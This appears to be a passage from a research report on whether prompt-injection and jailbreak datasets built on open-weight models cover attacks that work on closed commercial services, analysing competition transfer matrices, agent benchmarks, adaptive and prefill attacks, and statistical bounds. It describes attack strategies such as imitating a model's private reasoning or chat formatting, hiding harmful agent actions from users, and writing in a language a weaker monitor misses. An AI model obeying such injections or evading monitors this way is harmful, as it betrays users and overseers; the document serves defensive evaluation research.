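A transfer rate describes only the attacks in a dataset. To assess coverage, researchers need to take attacks that work on a closed model and ask whether somebody working only on open-weight models would have collected them. Few people publish such attacks, so the best evidence comes from two public competitions, whose organisers had successful attacks on many models and tried them on the others.

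### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Arena's organisers publicly released only attacks that had failed on every closed model. The Arena ran for three weeks, and the organisers published the results in March 2026. Each of its 41 scenarios gave an AI agent an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and placed the attacker's text in something the agent would read. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a shop's software, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots.

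Participants wrote the attacker's text. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an important email as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide this from the user. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the results describe the models themselves.

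Nine of the 13 models were closed: three Claude models, two GPT models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and two of Amazon's Nova models. The four open-weight models were Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The 464 participants saw the models only under random aliases. They made roughly 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main results, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13.

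The organisers then tried each of the 2,679 attacks in their curated set once on every model, including the one it had originally succeeded against. They added Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without its reasoning mode, neither of which had been in the competition. Models that cannot read screenshots received only 2,449 of the attacks. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus.

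Even the 2.5% success rate is inflated, because it includes the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus. It corresponds to about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 worked again, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 attacks (1.7%) worked on Opus.

### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model and a column for each target. Each cell gives the percentage of the source's attacks that succeed on the target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives these results from the Arena's matrix:

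| Attacks that had worked on | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | Success on other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50 | 44–81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12 | 12–69 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5 | Above 10 |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64 on more vulnerable models |

Cells in the same column share a target, so any differences between them come from the attacks. In the Opus column, attacks from Qwen3 VL did worst and attacks from Sonnet did best, apart from Opus's own. Any differences along a row come from the targets, because the attacks are the same. Comparing Opus attacks on Qwen with Qwen attacks on Opus, for example, is harder to interpret because both the attacks and the target change.

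The diagonal of the matrix contains each model's results on the attacks that originally broke it. In the Arena, these attacks often failed when tried again on the same model, partly because the organisers selected attacks that had worked once. Suppose a participant writes 20 injections that each have a 10% chance of success. About two will work and go into the dataset, but each will fail nine times out of ten when someone tries it again.

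The diagonal entry is therefore the right baseline for the rest of its row. If a model's attacks work on it 50% of the time and on another model 40% of the time, most of the failures on the other model are probably due to unreliable attacks rather than the change of model.

The cells also differ in how much data they contain. With 44 attacks from Opus, chance could move a rate near 50% by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The organisers rounded their figures, so the 0% for Qwen's attacks on Opus could mean one success rather than none. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is 1.3% with no successes and 2.0% with one.

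An earlier and larger competition produced a similar matrix. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tested them on 19 models. Attacks that had broken the more robust models again tended to work on the others. This time, attacks succeeded most often on the models they had originally broken (the diagonal), perhaps because the organisers had first used a stricter judge to remove doubtful successes.

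### One overlap, two percentages

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found the same asymmetry outside a competition. They gave agents 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six popular websites, taken from an existing test environment called REAL. For each task they wrote 35 injections, each combining a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, with a known way of manipulating language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on the attacker's button or link.

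Korgul and colleagues tested all six models on the same 630 combinations of task and injection. The combinations that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with only 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker models.

Much of this asymmetry arises because far more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5. Of the 630 combinations, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 88.8% of GPT-5's total and 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. The ratio between these percentages would be similar even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. About 43% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 would then work on DeepSeek-R1, and about 13% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would work on GPT-5, because those are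 the overall rates at which attacks worked on the two models.

The size of the overlap is more informative, because both percentages are about twice what unrelated weaknesses would produce. These are the results for all six models, with the averages and some of the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Successful attacks, out of 630 | Average transfer to the other five models (%) | Share of GPT-5's 80 attacks that also worked on it (%) |
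|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 80 | 82.5 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 104 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 128 | 68.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 171 | 55.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 192 | 51.1 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 273 | 39.1 | 88.8 |

The last column measures coverage within this list of 630 combinations. Someone who tried them all on DeepSeek-R1 and kept the successes would have 71 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, without using GPT-5. That is far better coverage than one would expect from the Arena's results.

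Some of the overlap may come from tasks that were easy to attack. The injections used a button in some tasks and a link in others, and 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved a button. If the button made a task easy to attack, the same attacks would succeed on many models whatever their wording. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, so some attacks may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out.

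### The argument against open-weight datasets

Results like these suggest an argument that datasets built on open-weight models miss the attacks that matter most:

1. Attacks that work on robust models also work on weak ones.
2. Attacks that work on weak models seldom work on robust ones.
3. Closed models are more robust than open-weight ones.
4. Therefore, datasets built on open-weight models lack most of the attacks that work on closed models.

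The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. If nearly every attack that works on Claude also works on Qwen, a researcher could in principle collect nearly all of them on Qwen. The argument needs the further claim that searches on weak models rarely find those attacks. The three stated premises also have exceptions.

### Attacks on robust models do not always break weaker ones

The Arena's 44 attacks on Opus are the most striking support for this premise, since they worked at least 44% of the time on every other model. But participants could switch between models and reuse attacks that had worked. If someone found an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and then succeeded with it on Opus, it would count as an attack on Opus even though it had already worked on Gemini. The organisers warn that this may have inflated their transfer results.

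Reuse also complicates the case against open-weight datasets. If participants first found many of the 44 attacks on weaker models, people can find attacks that work on Opus by searching on weaker models. The organisers could check which model each participant tried first, but they haven't published this analysis.

The choice of scenarios may have inflated the results too. The attacks on Opus come only from scenarios in which someone broke it, and those scenarios may be easier to break on every model. The attacks on Gemini come from hard scenarios as well. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which attackers broke both models.

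Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' matrix of four open-weight models contains a clear exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was the hardest of the four to attack, but attacks built on it worked on Qwen3 8B only 70% of the time, against 82% and 92% for attacks from the other two sources. They were also the least successful on Llama 3.1 70B, and were the most successful only on gpt-oss-20B, which comes from the same family. If the researchers replayed one attack per request, a few of these attacks may never have worked properly even on gpt-oss-120B, but that would explain only part of the gap.

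In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger exception. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write prompt injections against a chosen target, then tested this attacker on 100 new goals. When trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, the attacker succeeded on 36% of the goals against Luna and 76% against Llama 3.3 70B. But it never succeeded against a version of Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign training, which teaches a model to ignore instructions in outside material. An attacker trained directly against the SecAlign version succeeded 82% of the time, so that version had many weaknesses, but they were different from Luna's.

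Model size can also be a poor guide to whether attacks transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) measured how often jailbreaks that worked on larger models also worked on smaller ones. GCG's strings transferred well for most pairs of models, but jailbreaks found on Phi-3-medium, one of the larger models, almost never worked on the smaller models when each smaller model gave only one answer.

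### Attacks on weak models usually fail on robust ones

The evidence for this premise is more consistent. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' matrix, attacks from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B rarely worked on gpt-oss-120B. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar result for GCG strings built on the small Qwen3 4B. On tasks where these strings had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3 4B, they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

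However, the strings succeeded on Qwen3 32B 24.7% of the time when the researchers built a separate string for each task, and 36.0% of the time when one string had to work for many tasks. The failures on the closed models may therefore be due to the change of model family as much as to greater robustness. Strings built for many tasks also worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The Arena's organisers suggest that simple strategies are enough to break weak models, but that attacks on robust models have to exploit more general flaws in how models follow instructions. To study this, they used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Imitating a model's private reasoning was among the most effective strategies against GPT, Claude and the open-weight models. GPT and Claude were also relatively vulnerable to text that imitates the formatting that separates parts of a conversation.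 Some of the most effective strategies against the open-weight models were not especially effective overall.

A dataset built only on the open-weight models would therefore probably contain a different mix of strategies from one built on GPT or Claude, which is a much smaller problem than missing a strategy altogether. The strategies' overall success rates also differed only modestly, from 1.6% to 4.3%, and some participants used the same strategy repeatedly, so the ranking partly reflects who used each one. If each strategy counts as one attack, an open-weight dataset might cover closed models fairly well even when most of its prompts fail on them.

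Attacks from an open-weight model can still work on a strong closed model. Forty attacks from gpt-oss-120B succeeded 70% of the time when replayed on GPT-5. But gpt-oss-120B was itself hard to break with that method, so this exception also raises the question of whether closed models are more robust than open-weight ones.

### Closed models are not always more robust

Claude and GPT were the most robust families in the Arena, but other closed models were more vulnerable. Attacks in the competition succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, compared with 4.8% for the open-weight Kimi K2. Both models ran with their reasoning modes on, so reasoning mode doesn't explain the difference. In the rerun, the closed Nova 1 Premier was almost as vulnerable as the open-weight Qwen3 VL.

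In the 2025 competition, the models most vulnerable to attacks developed against other models included both OpenAI's closed o3-mini and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. In Korgul and colleagues' test, more attacks worked on the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

Developers can also make an open-weight model more robust. Shilov and colleagues added small adjustable controls to GPT-OSS-20B that reduce how much parts of the model attend to text marked as untrusted. The best of their trained attackers then succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 36% against Luna. This defence applies only where untrusted text is marked, so it doesn't make the model more robust in general.

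Whether a model is closed is therefore a poor guide to how robust it is. An open-weight dataset's likely coverage of attacks on Claude may differ from its coverage of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What would work and what a search would find

An open-weight dataset can miss an attack on a closed model in two ways. Either the attack doesn't work on the source model, or it would have worked but nobody found it there. Write W for all the attacks that would work on the source, T for all those that would work on the target, and D for the dataset. If the dataset contains only attacks that work on the source, then

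coverage = (|W ∩ T| / |T|) × (|D ∩ T| / |W ∩ T|)

The left-hand fraction is the proportion of successful attacks on the target that would also work on the source, and coverage cannot exceed it. The right-hand fraction is the proportion of those shared attacks that the search finds.

Suppose 100 attacks would work on a closed model and 90 of them would also work on an open-weight model. A dataset built with the open-weight model could then cover at most 90% of those 100 attacks. But if 10,000 attacks would work on the open-weight model and a researcher collects 300 of them at random, the dataset will contain about three of the 90, so it will cover only about 3% of the attacks that would work on the closed model.

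This explains how the Arena's results could differ so much from those of Korgul and colleagues. Korgul and colleagues tried every injection on their list on every model, so coverage equalled the ceiling. In the Arena, participants chose what to write, and the organisers kept at most nine successes per scenario. The attacks collected on Opus suggest that the ceiling is fairly high, since many of them work on open-weight models. But of the 276 attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, at most one worked on Opus.

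Real searches may do worse than a random sample because they tend to find the easiest attacks first. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' program stopped working on a request as soon as an attack received the top score. After ten attempts per request, it had reached a score of at least 4 on all 50 requests with Qwen3 8B, and the top score on 62% of them. With gpt-oss-120B, it had reached at least 4 on 40% of requests and the top score on 28%. The program therefore kept revising its attacks on gpt-oss-120B long after it would have stopped on Qwen. The fiftieth attempt might have produced an attack strong enough for both models, but on Qwen the program had often stopped before then.

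Shilov and colleagues' attackers provide the most direct comparison between searching on an open-weight model and searching on the closed target. These are their success rates, in percent, on the 100 new goals:

| Attacker trained on | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | GPT-OSS-20B with the new defence | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97 | 85 | 10 | 6 |
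| GPT-OSS-20B with the new defence | 89 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 31 | 2 | 36 |

The attacker trained on plain GPT-OSS-20B succeeded almost every time against that model but almost never against Luna. The attacker trained on Luna did well against both. So most of the attacks it found for Luna would also have worked on GPT-OSS-20B, but training on GPT-OSS-20B alone didn't lead to them. An attacker that already succeeds 95% of the time gains little from learning harder attacks.

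The 87% in the bottom row probably overestimates the ceiling. While training on Luna, the attacker also trained against GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, which encouraged attacks that worked on both. But the attacker still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, which it had not trained against.

Testing with a stored benchmark would not have revealed any of this. The fixed attacks in InjecAgent, the older test suite from which the researchers took their attack goals, succeeded 0% of the time on both GPT-OSS-20B and Luna.

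### Robustness or closed weights

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't change how it responds to a prompt. If closed models need different attacks, the reason must be something that tends to accompany closed weights, such as more safety training, different data or greater difficulty in searching for attacks. Robustness is the most obvious candidate. If that is the reason, a robust open-weight model might be a better source of attacks on closed models than a weak closed model.

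Research on image classifiers offers some support, since the experimenters built their attacks on models whose weights they had. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on robust classifiers, which are trained to resist attacks, transferred to other models better than attacks built on ordinary classifiers, even between different architectures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred well among robust classifiers but poorly between robust and ordinary ones. Language models may behave differently because they process instructions rather than images.

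Shilov and colleagues come closest to testing the idea on language models. Both defences changed the robustness of GPT-OSS-20B while its weights stayed open. The share of successful attacks on Luna rose from 1% with the plain model as the source to 6% with either defended version. The test used 100 goals, so chance could explain the difference. Even if the increase is real, 6% is far below the 36% from training on Luna itself. The remaining gap could come from weaknesses peculiar to Luna, or these defences could be failing to imitate whatever makes Luna robust.

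For the most robust models, the Arena results can't separate the two explanations, because none of the four open-weight models tested was as robust as Claude or GPT. They do show that using closed models to build a dataset isn't enough. Attacks developed on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time, so a dataset built on those three models would also have missed most of the attacks that worked on Opus.

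A better experiment would choose source models in matched pairs. Researchers would first run the same attack method on many open and closed models, with the same goals and number of attempts, and without using the models' weights. They would then pair open models with closed models that had similar attack success rates, including some pairs of weak models and some of robust ones. Each human attacker would work on only one model, so that nobody could carry attacks from one model to another. They would then take equal numbers of successful attacks from each source model in each scenario, and try each one several times on closed models that nobody had attacked before.

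For each target, they could fit the model

logit Pr(success) = a + bR + cC + dF

R is the measured robustness of the source, C is 1 if the source is closed and 0 if it is open, and F is 1 if the source and target come from the same family. If b is positive and c is close to zero, robustness matters and closed weights have no further effect. If c stays clearly positive, closed models share something that robustness doesn't capture, and even a very robust open-weight source would be a poor substitute for a closed one. F is needed since an attack on one Claude model may work on another simply because Anthropic trained them similarly.

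The researchers would also have to measure robustness separately for each kind of attack. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B resisted most jailbreaks from other open-weight models. But 27% of Korgul and colleagues' prompt injections worked on it, compared with 20% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13% on GPT-5. GPT-OSS-120B might therefore be a good source of jailbreaks for a dataset about closed models but a much weaker source of prompt injections.

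## How a commercial service differs from the model inside it

Even an open-weight model that responded to every prompt exactly as Claude does would be an imperfect stand-in for Claude, because people reach Claude through a service that Anthropic runs. An attack from a dataset has to get past everything in that service. According to the *International AI Safety Report* update, developers now combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so an attack that beats one safeguard may still fail against another.

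### What surrounds the model

A replay through a provider's programming interface tests only some parts of the service:

| Part of the service | What it does | What the replay tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Block suspicious prompts or answers | Any filters on that interface, which may differ from those in the provider's app |
| System prompt | Gives the model hidden instructions before the user's message | Usually not the app's instructions |
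| Tools | Let the model search, read files, run code or send email | Only the tools the evaluator connects |
| Account monitoring | Finds and bans people who keep sending harmful requests | Very little, because a short test may end before the provider acts |
| Updates | Change the model, filters or system prompt, sometimes without notice | The version running on that day |

When there are filters, the attack success rate is the product of three probabilities:

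ASR = Pr(prompt passes the input filter) × Pr(model complies, if the prompt passes) × Pr(answer passes the output filter, if the model complies)

Suppose one service has no filters, and its model complies with 10% of the stored attacks. Another has an input filter that lets 20% of them through, and its model complies with half of those. Both services have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, but an attacker who learned to get past the second service's filter might succeed about half the time. To succeed that often against the first service, the attacker would need better attacks on the model itself.

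Attack datasets built with open-weight models usually contain attacks selected because they worked on a model with no filters around it. Even if such a dataset represents attacks on the closed model well, it could represent attacks on the commercial service poorly, because the service may also have filters.

Updates also affect open and closed models differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes companies putting more effort into finding and quickly fixing jailbreaks, whereas developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A stored attack can therefore keep working on the same open-weight model for years but suddenly stop working on a closed service. When that happens, outsiders usually can't tell whether the provider changed the model, a filter or the system prompt.

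### Working out what stopped an attack

Young (2025) acknowledges this problem in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*. TEMPEST is an adaptive attack in which a language model holds several conversations with the target at once, drops the unpromising ones and continues the rest. Young tested it on ten models from eight developers, with 100 harmful requests for each model. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests for six models and on 42% to 78% for the other four.

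Young reached all ten models through a cloud service, and notes that providers may have added safety layers there that the models lack. The study can't separate the effect of those layers from the models' own resistance. Where the attack succeeded 42% of the time, the model may have been trained to resist it, or a safety layer may have blocked many of the attempts.

Young writes that access to the weights would help but was unavailable for most of the models. Yet at least four (Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models) are open-weight. Researchers could run these on their own machines with the same settings and compare the results with those from the cloud. A clear difference would suggest the service was affecting the attacks. Outsiders can't do this for Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they would need the provider to run the test with its filters switched off, as the Arena's organisers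 asked companies to do.

### The same attacks in different software

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the software around a model while keeping the model the same. INFUSE is a set of prompt-injection tests for agents that work through a computer's command line. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attack scenarios, such as making the agent upload a private key.

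In the main tests, the models ran in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model issue one command at a time. The researchers then took cases in which an attack had succeeded and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The model, task and attack stayed the same. Of 456 cases, 102 (22.4%) still worked:

| Software | Model | Cases replayed | Still worked | 95% interval | Tasks completed |
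|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 7 (28.0%) | 14.3–47.6% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 23 (18.9%) | 12.9–26.7% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98 | 35 (35.7%) | 26.9–45.6% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 25 (21.2%) | 14.8–29.4% | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-Nano | 43 | 4 (9.3%) | 3.7–21.6% | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 8 (16.0%) | 8.3–28.5% | 56.0% |

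In nearly half of the cases, one company's model ran in another company's software. When the same company made both, 44 of 236 attacks (18.6%) still worked.

The software probably doesn't account for the whole drop. As in the Arena, attacks selected after a single success would sometimes fail if rerun in Mini-SWE-Agent itself. If half of them succeeded on a second run there, the new software would account only for the fall from about 50% to 22%.

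Some attacks may also have failed because the agent wasn't working properly. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the replayed tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. It had completed 62.6% in Mini-SWE-Agent while under attack, though on a wider range of tasks. An agent that gets stuck before it opens the file containing the injection will appear to have resisted it. In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of all 19 models, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this was because many of its runs hit a spending limit and ended early.

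The 22.4% is a transfer rate, so it doesn't show how many of Claude Code's weaknesses a dataset built in simpler software would cover.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences that a provider could add without telling users, on five models, both open and closed, and a set of tasks on which attacks had worked especially well. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Instructions warning the model about injected commands reduced this to 14.3%, while two separate filter models reduced it only to about 44%. Rewording the material before the agent read it reduced the average to 41.9%, but made attacks more successful on two of the models. An evaluator who can't see a product's system prompt therefore can't see whether it includes such a warning, which might cut the attack success rate by three quarters.

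### Attacks that need a particular kind of access

Some attacks on open-weight models can't be sent to most closed services. Anyone running a model on their own machine can write the start of its answer and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 versions of this attack and found that it consistently worked on all the major open-weight models of the time. A provider can block it by not letting users write any part of the answer, though some providers have allowed prefilling on some closed models.

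The UK AI Security Institute points out that people with a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing or switch off any filters supplied with it. An open-weight model's attack success rate that includes these methods is a poor guide to what users of a closed service could do. The Institute adds that more permissive access to closed models, such as letting customers fine-tune them, may create similar weaknesses.

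Other attacks depend on what a product connects to its model. Nguyen and colleagues hid instructions in file names, file contents, settings files, archives and command output, none of which exist in a plain chat. A consumer product might also read the user's email, or it might remember earlier conversations, in which case an instruction planted in one conversation could affect another weeks later.

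A dataset of chat prompts misses these product-specific attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks would work on a service, and 400 of them need to arrive through its email connection. The dataset can cover at most 60% of the total, even if it was produced with the same model the service uses. Researchers can partly fix this by giving an open-weight model similar tools, as Nguyen and colleagues did with seven models. But they can't copy tools and memory systems whose details the provider keeps private.

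Filters can also create weaknesses. The Institute notes that an attacker might write in a language or code that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't. A researcher testing a single model with no monitor would have no reason to look for this attack, and a small open-weight model might not understand the message anyway.

### What fixed prompts miss when attackers adapt

Real attackers can also respond to a refusal, which a stored prompt can't do. Cisco, which sells AI security products, has compared fixed prompts with adaptive conversations in two studies. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, and *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed ones. In the adaptive tests, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking parts or escalate gradually.

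These are some of the attack success rates, in percent, with a few single-message figures worked out from the published differences:

| Model | Single message | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (open) | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B (open) | 15.33 | 25.86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (closed) | 34.15 | 88.30 |
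| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (closed) | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova Lite (closed) | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Nova 2 Lite (closed) | 34.05 | 7.89 |

Across the eight open-weight models, the average attack success rate rose from 13.11% with single messages to 64.21% in conversations. Among the closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally robust to single messages, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator using only fixed prompts would have missed this difference.

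On Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, adaptive attacks succeeded much less often than single messages. This is odd, because an attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one limited to fixed prompts when both have the same goals. The most likely explanation is that Cisco's two tests used different requests and techniques. If so, the gap between their results reflects more than adaptation for the other models too.

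The two studies also can't show whether closed models are more robust than open ones, because they used different prompts and seem to have counted successes differently. Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the attacker reached the goal at any point. Conley and Chang counted individual attacks, with about 4.8 in each conversation. If every conversation with Claude Opus 4.5 contained that many attacks, its 11.16% success rate could mean that 11% to 54% of conversations included a success. The open-weight study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, as both attacker and judge in the conversations.

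Conley and Chang say their results describe the models, not finished products with system prompts and filters. But they could reach the closed models only through the companies' interfaces, so they face the same problem as Young.

Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, and both reports argue for more security testing, so independent replication would be useful. Others have found the same pattern, though. Chang and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others on 12 defences, in which fixed attacks often succeeded close to 0% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

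Adaptive attacks are also easier for a provider to notice. Young's program sent 7,974 messages to gpt-oss-120B for 100 harmful requests, or about 80 per request. It sent only 115 in total to Mistral Large 3, which complied almost immediately. On a closed service, a person who sends dozens of suspicious messages for each request might lose their account before succeeding. Results from a researcher's approved account could therefore overestimate how well an ordinary attacker would do.

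### How long experts take to break a system

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is one that works for many harmful requests. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies calls time a rough measure and says that the team has broken every system it has tried. The UK AI Security Institute's report gives these comparisons:

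| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes (older) | More than 7 hours (newer) |
| Recent models from two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

A written summary published with the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies doesn't give that figure in the transcript and says only that safeguards have improved much less when attackers can change the weights. The figure probably comes from the last row of the table, since five hours is 15 times 20 minutes.

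The summary leaves out that the Institute compared open-weight models with *well-defended* closed models. The Institute adds that the open-weight times were similar to those for less well-defended providers and kinds of request. Against the closed provider that took 30 minutes to break, the ratio would be only 1.5, so the "15 times" figure is accurate for one comparison but misleading about closed models in general. The 20 minutes for open-weight models may also include attacks that change the weights, which no dataset of prompts could contain.

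Davies attributes the improvement in closed systems mainly to deliberate investment, including in separate filters for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, and much less to more capable models. If so, part of the difference between 20 minutes and five hours comes from the service around the closed model. An attack found on an open-weight model might then work equally well on biological and other requests when sent to the closed model alone, but fail on biological requests when sent to the service.

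The two systems released six months apart show how a stored dataset can mislead. The experts broke the older one using a publicly known weakness and got answers to 98% of the harmful requests. They had to invent an attack for the newer one, and got answers to 89%. A dataset of public attacks might have broken the older system but failed completely on the newer one, making it look safe even though experts could break it in a day.

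More recent results show a similar spread among closed services. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The nonprofit wrote a program that combines known jailbreak techniques in new ways and ran it on four closed models. The program found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 for $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers estimate would cost more than $14,000 to break this way.

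Some of the successful attacks used only techniques from public forums and code repositories, so public material can be enough to break a closed service with weak safeguards. For the two stronger services, the result shows only what this program could do with limited resources. FAR.AI warns that skilled attackers who learn from each attempt would probably find more attacks that work, and reports that on some models such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

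## How to bound what the dataset leaves unknown

An evaluator who has only an open-weight dataset can put numerical limits on some of what it leaves out. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 attacks, all written from 30 templates and all successful on an open-weight model. The evaluator can send prompts to a closed model but has no attacks that anyone developed on it. They can estimate the transfer rate, which is the share of the 2,000 attacks that also work on the closed model, fairly precisely. They can estimate how well a filter that recognises those attacks would protect the closed model only within wide limits, and they can barely limit the number of working attacks the dataset lacks.

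### Replaying a random sample

The evaluator picks 300 of the 2,000 attacks at random and sends each one once. Suppose none of them works. If the transfer rate were p and the tries were independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1%, that is 4.9%, so a transfer rate above 1% would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. For n tries without a success, the 95% upper limit is

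p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur applies it to existing benchmarks. If a model gave no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent prompts, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts, the size of StrongREJECT, would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time.

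Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%.

Suppose instead that the judge marks 42 of the 300 attacks as successful, an ASR of 14% per attempt. The exact 95% interval runs from about 10% to 18%. It is slightly wider than necessary because the standard formula doesn't adjust for the evaluator having tested 15% of the dataset.

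The interval is valid only if the attacks are chosen at random. If the evaluator had tested the first 300 attacks in the file, or the 300 that looked most promising, they could have inferred little about the other 1,700.

### Attacks that share a template

With a random sample, the interval is valid for the 2,000 attacks in the file, however similar they are. But the evaluator probably cares more about attacks of this kind in general, including ones from templates the builder didn't use. For that purpose, 300 attacks from 30 templates give less information than 300 independent tests, because a closed model that resists one attack from a template will probably resist the next one too. Real collections also contain such similar attacks. In the Arena's largest template cluster, a single participant wrote all 63 of the near-identical successes.

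The usual correction is the design effect, which comes from survey research:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

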